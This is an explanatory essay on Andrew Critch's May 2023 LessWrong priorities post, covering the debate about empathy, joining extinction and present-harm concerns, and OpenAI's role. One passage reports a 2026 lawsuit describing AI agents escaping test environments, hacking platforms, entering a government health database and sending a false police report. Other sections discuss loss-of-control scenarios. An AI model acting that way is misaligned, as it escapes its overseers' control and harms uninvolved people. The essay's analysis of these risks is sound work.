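# Andrew Critch's May 2023 call for empathy, unified AI concerns and less vilifying of OpenAI

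## What did Andrew Critch ask for in May 2023, and why then?

Andrew Critch is a mathematician and AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. On 24 May 2023, he published *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about dangerous AI takes place. "X-safety" is work to prevent existential risk, in this case the risk that AI leads to human extinction or something comparably grave. Critch made three requests, all in the post's subtitle. He wanted people who disagree about AI to show each other more empathy and to treat extinction risk and present harms, such as bias and job loss, as one cause. He also wanted less vilifying of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

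Critch began by complaining mildly that nobody seemed able to remember his views because they didn't match those of any one camp. The complaint was fair, since in the same post he supported a pause on the most advanced AI, called himself a fan of OpenAI, which then led the field, and proposed banning its main investor, Microsoft, from large-scale AI.

### Critch's career

By his own account Critch had spent about twelve years trying to reduce x-risk. The worry dated from 2010, when the machine-learning professor Andrew Ng visited Berkeley and convinced him that people then alive would see AGI, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work people do. (Ng later compared fears about AGI to fears of overpopulation on Mars.)

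While finishing a mathematics doctorate at Berkeley, Critch co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. He then traded stocks by algorithm at Jane Street in New York as a way of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. From 2015 to 2017 he was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit among the first organisations to work on the dangers of superhuman AI. He founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which helps research groups with their operations, and in 2017 became the first full-time employee of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

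Critch also co-founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2019, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the fund took over from BERI in distributing grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By 2023 Critch's main job was running Encultured AI, which Tech Policy Press described in *Andrew Critch* as a small AI-focused video game company, and he spent about a day a week at CHAI. So when he wrote that safety advocates were making some things worse, he was writing about colleagues and their organisations, including several he had started.

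### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Users soon drew threats and declarations of love from the chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 itself in March.

Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter (the FLI letter) asking AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Mathews (2023) reported in *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* that more than 1,200 people, including Elon Musk, had signed within about a day. Critch was an early signatory.

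In the eight days before Critch's post, OpenAI's leaders twice asked governments to regulate their industry. On 16 May the chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" (CBS News, 2023). He proposed a new agency, and licensing and testing requirements for AI models before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. On 22 May OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They thought the world would probably need an inspectorate for the most powerful systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The inspectorate's proposed powers included inspections, audits and limits on deployment, as quoted in International Business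 Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*.

Critch cited the testimony and the new post. He wrote at that time because companies had begun to talk openly about extinction, and he feared that a hostile reception would lead them to stop.

### The six points

The post is a numbered list with six headings: pausing, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, x-risk in general, and how to approach AI risk.

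On pausing, Critch wanted individuals, companies and states to halt the development of superintelligence by collective bargaining, along the lines of the FLI letter.

Critch was "on-net, a fan" of OpenAI. He thought the company had reduced x-risk overall, chiefly by giving the public something concrete to argue about, and that it had done what it said it would. He could not yet tell whether he agreed with its plans for superintelligence and expected to find out "over the next year or two". He wrote that "the world is vilifying OpenAI too much", a criticism he did not limit to the safety community, although most of the people who answered him belonged to it.

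Critch was harsher on Microsoft. He wanted federal sanctions for what he called reckless deployment, and a ban on Microsoft training large models or deploying AI at scale, strict enough to leave it "completely out of the running" as a developer of AGI. He also wanted the world to buy OpenAI back from Microsoft and put it under more responsible investors. He thought the purchase had to come with the ban, because otherwise Microsoft might spend the proceeds on more AI research. The part on Meta is mostly about its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, whom Critch thought safety advocates had treated rudely for years.

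On x-risk in general, he argued for uniting concern about extinction with concerns about fairness, bias and unemployment, and against "pivotal acts". A pivotal act is a unilateral move, by whoever first has a sufficiently powerful AI, that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. Some safety researchers had come to see this as the most realistic way out. Critch thought that grand strategy by powerful people and institutions usually raises x-risk, and that they do better by trying to work well as part of society. A pause and a pivotal act can both prevent anyone from building the dangerous system, but it mattered a great deal to Critch whether the others had agreed to stop.

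Critch favored democratic processes for deciding how much risk to run, and did not want to impose his own answer beyond taking part in the conversation. He was "laissez-faire" about protests. He thought "the remainder of May 2023" was a bad time for them, because AI companies were starting to acknowledge x-risk, but he did not want anyone to stay home because of his opinion. One reader found this bizarre, objecting that Critch was a member of the public too and could not recuse himself, and that people who feel moved to protest deserve honest criticism of their tactics. Critch was "somewhat-desperately positive" about empathy, and called its absence the most important and neglected problem in x-safety at that moment. He admitted that he did not know what to do about it beyond setting an example. If readers remembered one idea from the post, he wanted it to be "Please try to be nice to people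 you disagree with".

LessWrong's readers liked Critch's post, which had 268 points (the site's tally of weighted votes) and 39 comments by June 2026. Only one other piece he posted there between the end of 2022 and March 2026 scored higher.

### The risk estimates

A plea for good manners can sound like the work of someone who thinks the danger is modest. Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20%, and at under 10% without a major international effort to regulate how people use AI. He called the chance of an adequate effort "small but worth pursuing" and gave no number for it, but his other figures set a lower limit. Write *r* for the chance of adequate regulation, *s* for the chance of survival with it, and *q* for the chance of survival without it. Then

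0.20 = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *q*, which gives *r* = (0.20 − *q*) / (*s* − *q*).

The lowest possible *r* is about 11% (0.10 / 0.90), which assumes that adequate regulation guarantees survival (*s* = 1) and that *q* is 0.10, the highest value Critch allowed. A lower value for either raises *r*. If regulation gave only even odds of survival, *r* would have to be 25%. So "small" here means at least one chance in nine, which is more hope for international regulation than the tone of the passage suggests. Under the assumptions that give 11%, each extra percentage point on the chance of regulation adds about nine-tenths of a point to the chance of survival, which is a good reason to pursue it.

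Critch also divided the risk by cause. He gave 15–25% to extinction by an out-of-control singleton, a single AI system that gains decisive power over the world. He had put this scenario, the classic one in the field, at 10–15% until he saw what he called Microsoft's recent behaviour. He gave about 50% to multipolar failure, a catastrophe produced by many AI systems and institutions interacting, even if each system obeys its owner. The two total 65–75%, which leaves 5–15 points of his 80% for everything else. He offered no model for these numbers, and they are best read as one experienced person's judgement.

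Multipolar failure is the less familiar idea, and most of the post depends on it. Critch expected AGI within ten years and thought humanity would probably survive its arrival. In his central scenario, the systems do what their creators and users want, but those creators and users are competing companies and states. Over some years, people gradually lose control of how the global economy works, and a combination of AI-accelerated pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict kills them, with no rogue machine that anyone could switch off. In an earlier essay, Critch had called the forces at work "robust agent-agnostic processes", meaning patterns that continue whichever firms or machines take part.

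If that is the likeliest way to die, then making each AI obedient would not save anyone, and survival would depend on whether rival groups can still make and keep agreements. Empathy would then be part of the safety problem. Someone who expects a singleton has less reason to think so, because they expect the outcome to depend mainly on whether one developer gets one system right.

One reader doubted the 50%, arguing that multipolar failure is fundamentally a failure of coordination and foresight, and that AI might well fix both before it became powerful enough to transform the world. The reader put the chance of this happening in time at perhaps 30–46% or more, and the chance of doom at around 40%.

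Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, asked whether Critch had a success story for how humanity might avoid the multipolar outcome. Critch replied, "I do not, but thanks for asking," and then gave his best attempt. For the technical part, he pointed to the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal by the researcher David Dalrymple for checking an AI's plans against a formal model of the world before anyone acts on them. It would need to be paired with global limits on computing power, backed by records and audits. His best guess at a full solution was a worldwide framework or social norm covering all computation, with special treatment for computation in human brains. More specifically, though he thought this less likely, he imagined a new theory joining information theory, computational complexity and thermodynamics, good enough to set thresholds below which people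 could think and use AI freely without being able to destroy civilisation. He said the guess was not optimistic.

Dai also asked how anyone could be "bullish" on democratic processes while believing they had an 80% chance of ending in extinction. Critch answered that the alternatives were more likely to end in extinction, and Dai asked why. The closest the post comes to an argument is its passage against pivotal acts, which makes a claim about how powerful actors tend to behave but gives no cases to support it. Dai also suggested aiming for AI that is competent at philosophy, arguing that if the systems really are obedient, people could ask them to solve the bargaining problem, and this would fail only if the systems were bad at such problems.

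Critch later became more pessimistic. In October 2024 he put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 85%, the sum of two figures, 35% and 50%. The 50% equals his earlier figure for multipolar failure, and the 35% is well above his earlier range for a singleton. His 2023 estimate ran to 2073, so he now expected slightly more risk in roughly half the time.

### The statement of 30 May

Another commenter had noticed that very few OpenAI employees and no Anthropic employees had signed the FLI letter. Critch advised against reading much into this, because statements about AI risk are notoriously hard to agree on, partly for political reasons. He expected the heads of the AI companies to find a way to voice more concern before the end of 2023, and invited readers to say he was wrong if they did not.

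On 30 May, six days after the post, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed the chief executives of three leading laboratories first, Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed, but Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, did, a week after Critch had proposed shutting Microsoft out of the field.

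Critch signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* too, where he is listed under "Encultured AI & UC Berkeley". His name was already on the page in a copy archived on 31 May.

Critch may have known the CAIS statement was coming when he wrote the post. He didn't mention it, but his advice against protests in "the remainder of May 2023" is oddly precise. Four days before the post, Survival and Flourishing .Com (SFC), a company Critch ran, had advertised in *Job Opening* for an engineer to build a system that would rank the signatories of AI petitions by authenticity, credentials and relevance. A connection between this project and the CAIS statement is doubtful, because the advertisement doesn't mention the statement and appeared only ten days before it, which left very little time to hire someone and build a platform. CAIS reported that it had verified signatures by email or personal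 contact.

The links on record came later. In October 2023, in *Web security task force contractors for AI safety announcements*, SFC sought security specialists to protect announcements by nonprofits "in our network", having seen attackers target such websites before. Verdict later reported on an open letter about deepfakes that had Critch as lead author and CAIS and OpenLetter.net, a petition site he co-founded, as partners. He may well have heard about the statement in advance, but the Senate testimony and OpenAI's post of 22 May would have been enough to make him think the companies were shifting.

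The prediction was narrow, but it came true seven months before its deadline. Altman had complained that the FLI letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he then signed a 22-word sentence that, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed, had hardly any more nuance. The commenter had already replied to Critch that the FLI letter mattered because its signatories wanted to slow AI down, which OpenAI and Anthropic had shown little sign of supporting. The sentence their chief executives signed on 30 May does not commit anyone to slowing AI down.

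## Should extinction risk and present harms be treated as one cause?

Critch's case for joining the two causes takes up only a few sentences of *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*. He thought survival depended on cooperation between rivals, so he worried that unfairness, bias and unemployment wear down the "fabric of society", which preserves "the capacity of our species to work together as a team". By this reasoning, anyone who reduces those harms is also doing x-safety work, and safety advocates who treat the harms as distractions hurt their own cause.

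Safety advocates often sorted worries about AI into "long term" and "short term", a dichotomy that had always made Critch feel "kinda gross". Some of them dismissed people who worked on bias as "near termist". The dichotomy also fits badly with Critch's own forecasts, which concern people already alive. People can object to being killed by AI within their own lifetimes without accepting longtermism, the view that the interests of far-future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now.

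Almost everyone in the field would accept that a pause or a treaty requires cooperation. It is much less clear how much biased software and lost jobs damage cooperation compared with other causes. Critch offered no evidence on this in the post, and the same reasoning would count work on housing policy and local newspapers as x-safety work. Even if all this work helps, it doesn't follow that someone who wants to prevent extinction should spend the next year on fairness. His longer writings partly fill this gap.

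### Fairness research and the production web

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored fields of AI research out of ten for how much they help with existential safety. Fairness in machine learning got 6 and accountability got 8. Preference learning, which teaches a system what its user wants and is close to the centre of technical alignment work, got 1. Critch thought technical research helps mainly by preparing for regulation, because governments can more easily demand something of AI companies once researchers have shown that it can be done.

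One reader replied that governments don't need to wait for better fairness techniques because simpler remedies already exist, and ranked the field lower for that reason. Critch also rated each field for neglect, and his neglect score for fairness fell from 7 in 2015 to 3 in 2020, so one more researcher there would add less than the 6 suggests.

About three weeks after the May 2023 post, Critch and Stuart Russell published *TASRA* (2023), a fuller account of how AI could harm a whole society. Russell is a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known academics to warn about advanced AI. *TASRA* sorts risks by who is accountable: nobody in particular, creators who misjudged the size or direction of a system's effects, creators who did not care, criminals, or states. Its introduction repeats the fabric-of-society argument, listing racism, misinformation and election interference among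 the "risk factors" for civilisation. But *TASRA* also makes a better argument by placing two invented stories side by side.

In the shorter story, scientists release an algorithm that predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some steal to get by. The police, who use the same algorithm, watch the unemployed more closely and arrest more of them. The arrests then feed the next round of predictions. Nobody intends this, and regulators fail to stop it because the data are public.

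The longer story, which illustrates multipolar failure, begins with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that companies that keep humans in charge can't compete, and most either automate fully or close. Automated firms in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing start to trade mainly with each other, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from people. Auditors can't follow its records. By the time everyone agrees that the web is using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on it too heavily to switch it off.

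Critch and Russell connect the two stories by remarking that part of humanity unfairly loses its power in the first, and that the same could happen to all of humanity. This version of the argument depends only on the claim that the small disaster and the large one have the same structure, in which many users act sensibly, nobody is accountable, and regulators arrive late. It doesn't require showing that discrimination weakens cooperation. An agency with the records and authority to break the arrest loop would have some of what it needed to notice a production web. Critch and Russell compare such an agency to the US Food and Drug Administration, which protects people from slow poisons, such as lead in food, that no single consumer could detect.

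The stories are still fiction, and nobody has quantified the link between present harms and extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that harms from existing AI could magnify other threats to human survival, but left estimating the likelihood to later work. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Critch co-wrote, acknowledges that TASRA does not explicitly consider everyone being killed. A reader can accept everything in TASRA and still think that bias contributes very little to the chance of extinction.

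In a June 2024 LessWrong essay addressed to technical researchers, Critch argued that no advance in AI safety is safe in itself. An AI that reliably obeys its users will also obey a user who wants help building something dangerous, so researchers have to think about which companies and governments will use their results, and for what. In May 2023 he had told safety researchers that work on bias was part of their cause, and he now argued that they could not do their own work properly without the kind of social analysis that people who study bias do routinely. One reader with long experience of measuring societal bias in AI agreed, and doubted that a test set of a few thousand examples could capture how a system behaves in society. Another thought that almost no human misuse could be worse than a superintelligence entirely out of control, so technical control would be worth having whoever ended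 up with it. Which view is right depends on how likely a singleton is, as does much else in Critch's thinking.

Critch also warned in the essay that large alliances often recruit by getting people to blur ideas they care about, such as "alignment", "security" and "existential safety". This warning applies to his own proposal. A movement that used one word for both unfair hiring software and human extinction would be easy to join, but its members might find out only later that they wanted different laws. It is possible, but harder than it sounds, to bundle the concerns as Critch asked while keeping the concepts separate.

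### The quarrel between the camps

Some of Critch's readers thought he was asking the wrong side to change. One commenter had met people working on bias who were hostile to the idea of extinction risk, and feared they would be satisfied once companies had made their chatbots bland. The fear is reasonable for demands about what a chatbot may say, since a company can meet them without making anything safer. It applies less to demands for audits, records and legal liability, which would be useful against both kinds of harm.

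Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, accepted the point about the fabric of society but thought the dismissiveness came mostly from the other side. A prominent example came in June 2023, when the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editorial, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering". Nobody has counted the dismissive remarks on each side, though, and Critch was writing for the people whose behaviour he had some chance of changing.

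The more serious critics worried about power. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan responded to the CAIS statement on its release by arguing that the greatest dangers of a technology usually come from the people who control it and use it to gather money and influence. Several of the people who control AI had just signed the statement. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a commentary in *Science* the same year, noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting teams that dealt with harms from their current products, and called the field's prevailing technical agenda inadequate.

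Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wanted institutions that would reduce existing harms and leave society better prepared for new ones. Critch wanted something close to this, although he had signed the statement they were criticising. The two sides were further apart on AI companies. Critch wanted safety advocates to work with the ethics camp and to be less hostile to OpenAI, but many in the ethics camp regarded companies like OpenAI as the main problem. He did not discuss what to do if these requests conflicted.

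### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The ethics camp's most common objection to a joint cause is that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from people whom AI is already hurting. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds several weak steps in this argument. For instance, one version holds that extinction talk feeds hype and investment, but ChatGPT could easily have caused both the investment and the fear. The paper concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from present harms.

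Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

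The extinction items made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group rated as more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction. After correction for the study's 69 preregistered hypotheses, this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051). The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Working back from its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 gives a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so that experiment is consistent with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as 0.42.

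This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both at once. Mowshowitz welcomed the finding in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, although he was annoyed that Hoes had announced it by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom". But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. They didn't require anyone to divide limited resources between the two concerns, as a regulator with twelve staff or a foundation with a fixed budget must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

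The experiments remove one reason for the camps to stay apart, but they do not test Critch's claim about how reducing unfairness affects extinction risk.

### How far apart are the researchers?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between the two fields by looking at who writes papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled each author by the share of safety and ethics keywords in that author's papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links were between people in the same group. A chain of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when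 the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

The gap is real, but some of the paper's language overstates it. Roytburg and Miller call the contact between the fields fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. With shuffled labels, the figure is still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the usual structure of scientific networks, in which a few people have many coauthors. Among authors with two or more papers, 51% had matched keywords from both lists, which is evidence against two isolated camps.

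Co-authorship is also a narrow measure. It misses people who read and use each other's work, and the study left out preprints, journals and company reports, where much safety research appears. Rare co-authorship doesn't imply hostility either; cardiologists seldom write papers with epidemiologists. The study supports Critch's impression that the two groups had not joined up by 2025, but it can't show that joining up would make anyone safer.

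### Alliances in 2025 and 2026

Academics have tried to bring safety and ethics researchers together through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which holds conferences for both fields. Roytburg and Miller, who wrote their paper for that community, praised the association as a first act of unification but observed that its calls for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

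Campaigners and lawyers have gone further, partly because the public responds to present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. For someone who mainly fears extinction, this is a more practical reason to join forces than an appeal to the fabric of society, because voters who care about their jobs may support the regulation that extinction warnings alone have not won.

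Florida's dispute with OpenAI grew from a complaint about an existing product into an attempt to control future ones, though the attempt came from a single state and not an alliance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which relies on Reuters, the state's attorney general sued in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

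The clearest case of an alliance is a lawsuit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The four are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes them as online safety and consumer advocacy groups. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, and they rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of 13 November.

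Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) treats present harms and extinction as stages of one problem. It opens with incidents from the previous few months, in which AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments and hacked another company's platform, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then turns to the death of everyone on Earth, and argues that systems which already break the law will only become more capable. Critch recommended this kind of connection, but the complaint's opening examples involve hacking and loss of control, which safety researchers had worried about for years, and don't include the bias, unfairness and unemployment that he named.

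The suit is also far from the spirit of Critch's request. Earlier in 2026, JB Branch, Public Citizen's director of AI governance, had accused the industry of fighting regulation and then crying for help "when the dangers they helped create come knocking". The suit does not single out OpenAI, and Critch was never against coercion as such, since he had proposed banning Microsoft from the field. But he had wanted to protect the companies' openness about extinction. The complaint quotes Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and uses both statements as evidence against their companies.

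## Was OpenAI being attacked too much, and did the attacks do harm?

The nonprofits' use of executives' own warnings against them is close to what Critch feared in 2023. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, he argued that OpenAI's helpful but visibly fallible products had lowered the risk of extinction by making public debate more concrete. He also argued that OpenAI was an easier target than companies that released and said less, because its products and statements were everywhere. Critch called piling on "shooting the messenger", because other companies would learn from it to be less forthright, and the world would then know less about the danger.

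One can accept either claim without the other. One commenter thought OpenAI's founding, research and products had clearly made things worse by starting a race, but also that some public criticism of it was frivolous or harmful, such as complaints about data privacy or calls for even more openness.

Tempers were high that spring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, had written in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Commenters on Critch's post were still arguing about whether Yudkowsky had called for nuclear strikes, which he had not. Elsewhere on LessWrong, a commenter worried about "tribal warfare" pointed out that people there were comparing OpenAI with the tobacco company Philip Morris. But when a member asked on 30 April for help with a week of picketing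 near OpenAI's headquarters, other users voted the request down to −21 points. Critch did not name any critics or quote any criticism he considered excessive, so the view that OpenAI was being attacked too much was his impression, though at least one reader who disagreed with him about Microsoft shared it.

### Did OpenAI's products lower the risk?

Critch also credited OpenAI's testimony to Congress and its charter, which he thought exposed the company to useful pressure from its staff and the public. His readers mostly argued about the products. Several agreed that ChatGPT had led a vast number of people to stop seeing AI risk as science fiction, and one considered it the best thing to happen to the discussion since Yudkowsky's early essays.

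The main reply was that the good effects that follow a release are different from its counterfactual impact, which is the difference it makes compared with not releasing. If OpenAI had never released GPT-4, its competitors would have felt less pressure, and the whole field might have moved more slowly. Another product would eventually have frightened the public, perhaps at the same stage of technical progress. In that case, OpenAI only frightened the public sooner, but the extra competition was a harm that would not otherwise have occurred.

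The commenter who relayed this argument accepted its logic but was less sure of the facts. Google and others were probably only about six months from releasing their own products, and slower releases might have let people get used to each one. ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 came out so close together that people noticed how fast AI was advancing.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #14*, imagined the world without OpenAI. DeepMind would be working quietly with little pressure to release anything, Anthropic would not exist, Microsoft would not be deploying chatbots, and investment would be much lower. He considered the race that OpenAI started "the decisive consideration, by far", though he allowed that one could argue it either way and said the matter was in the past. He now wanted nobody to train the next generation of models.

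Another commenter tried to identify the main point of disagreement with two deliberately unrealistic models. In the first, AGI arrives when computing power becomes cheap enough, regardless of anything else. OpenAI's work therefore doesn't bring AGI closer, but it produces GPT-3 and GPT-4 early, which gives researchers something to study and warns everyone else. In the second, computing power is irrelevant and AGI arrives after a fixed series of discoveries, made roughly in order. By making some of them early, OpenAI makes AGI arrive sooner and leaves people less time to prepare.

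The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second model, and guessed that without OpenAI something like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later. The commenter granted that OpenAI might well be better than 90% of the companies that could have been in its place, but did not think this made up for the lost years. If so, thanking OpenAI for raising the alarm would mean thanking it for warning about a problem it had helped to cause.

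The estimates of six months and three to seven years are based on different comparisons. Six months is roughly how far behind Google was once OpenAI had shown that large language models worked. The longer estimate also assumes that OpenAI never made its earlier bets on scaling GPT-2 up into GPT-3 and on training from human feedback. Anyone defending a particular release can use the shorter estimate. Critch at times compared OpenAI with its "not existing at all", and the longer estimate is relevant to that comparison.

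### When is it good to bring language models forward?

Another reply counted only the years in which alignment research could be useful. Before language models, much of that research assumed that an advanced AI would work like a conventional computer program, relentlessly pursuing a goal without understanding what people meant by it. Language models made some of that work look like a dead end. If most earlier research was going to be useless, OpenAI used up few useful years, because those years began only when there were language models to study. A different participant restated this in terms of "preparation time", which starts when researchers can make real headway and ends with AGI.

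Some invented dates show what must be true for this argument to hold. Suppose that in the real world language models arrive in 2022 and AGI in 2032, which leaves ten years to prepare. The table compares this with three possible worlds without OpenAI.

| World without OpenAI | Language models | AGI | Preparation time | OpenAI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI always comes ten years after language models | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years | none |
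| Only computing power decides when AGI comes | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years | 5 years gained |
| Language models were nearly due, but OpenAI's success drew money into AGI | 2023 | 2035 | 12 years | 2 years lost |

OpenAI adds preparation time only if it brought language models forward by more years than it brought AGI forward. Earlier research may also have some value. If a year of it was worth a fifth of a later year, the five years lost in the first row were worth one later year. In general, if OpenAI brought language models forward by *m* years and AGI by *a* years, and an early year is worth a fraction *w* of a later one, the gain is (1 − *w*) × *m* − *a*.

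One participant guessed that language models arrive a fairly predictable time before AGI, because they are useful enough to drive its development. This guess matches the first row, where OpenAI did little harm to preparation and no good. People would still have lost several years of ordinary life before a technology that might kill them arrived.

The argument also supports ChatGPT less well than it supports the research behind it. As another commenter pointed out, safety researchers already had access to OpenAI's earlier models and were doing good work on them before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT added public attention and a surge of investment that went mostly into making AI more capable. A defender answered that the hype was bound to come eventually and that it was better for it to come early, while there was still time to regulate. None of the participants had data on how much later the hype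 would have come without OpenAI, and nobody could support a verdict as strong as "net-positive".

### OpenAI and Microsoft

Critch's readers also found it odd that he was a fan of OpenAI but wanted to ban its main investor from large-scale AI. Microsoft could release its chatbot only because OpenAI had chosen it as a partner, and one commenter thought the consequences had been fairly predictable. Mowshowitz considered the partnership by far the largest decision OpenAI had made under Altman. He did not know whether Google, Apple or Amazon would have offered a better deal, but he held OpenAI responsible for the reckless deployments that followed.

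Mowshowitz credited Wei Dai with the objection that if OpenAI deserves praise because ChatGPT's failures taught people about the risk, Microsoft deserves more, because its chatbot failed more alarmingly and the company had more obviously put profit ahead of safety. One reader replied that a company visibly trying hard and still failing is more worrying than one that hardly tried, and that far more people used ChatGPT. The reader admitted not having checked this impression with any laypeople.

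Critch could have avoided this problem by judging companies on how responsibly they behave, and he did criticize Microsoft as reckless. But by that standard, OpenAI's choice of Microsoft as a partner counts against OpenAI, and Critch said he regarded Microsoft's early support for OpenAI as positive. He praised OpenAI for the effects of its products and condemned Microsoft for its conduct, and he never applied both tests to both companies.

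### Did rudeness make Yann LeCun's arguments worse?

Critch's closest thing to evidence for the claim about incentives was the case of Yann LeCun. He remembered LeCun's earlier views as thoughtful, especially the view that clear, well-codified laws would be crucial to making AI safe. Between roughly 2015 and 2020, he said, many safety advocates were "incredibly rude" to LeCun, online and in private. By 2023 Critch thought LeCun's public opinions on AI risk were of much lower quality, and he blamed many of LeCun's opponents for the decline. He regretted not objecting to the rudeness sooner, and feared that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei would change in the same way.

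One commenter asked for examples of the public rudeness, which the post does not give. Another thought Critch was giving LeCun far too much credit, since other people's rudeness doesn't excuse repeating bad arguments after someone has pointed out their flaws. A third agreed with Critch about what to do next, but treated blame as a separate question. This commenter had recently toned down a hostile draft twice because of feedback from early readers, and had since added several items to a pre-publication checklist.

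Mowshowitz suspected that Critch had cause and effect backwards. In his view, the leaders of the other labs had improved their opinions and behaved more responsibly than Meta, and it was no coincidence that people treated them with more respect. He still agreed that people should be nicer.

Even if Critch was right about LeCun, the case fits poorly with his theory that companies under attack will go quiet, because LeCun kept talking. The chief executives Critch worried about did not go quiet either, at least at first, since all three signed the CAIS statement within a week. Perhaps they would have said more if they had faced less hostility. Testing that would require a record of what several companies disclosed before and after heavy criticism, and Critch did not offer one.

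### From vilifying to "promoting enmity"

In March 2026 Critch published a more general version of the argument, *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, which describes a chain from promoting enmity to conflict to catastrophe. He used "promoting enmity" to mean drawing attention to hostility between groups in ways that make the hostility more likely. He did not object to conflict as such, because people in conflict may still look for a solution that suits both sides, whereas enemies generally don't.

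Critch graded the promotion of enmity by audience and emphasis. Declining to say whether two leaders hate each other doesn't promote enmity at all. Telling an unconnected colleague once that they do is minimal promotion, and telling a few colleagues who have links to both sides is weak. Announcing in a meeting of the two groups that they obviously want to destroy each other is moderate, and warning one leader in a prominent social media post that the other hates them is strong. Someone who sincerely believes in the hostility can still be promoting enmity, because they can choose how often and where to mention it.

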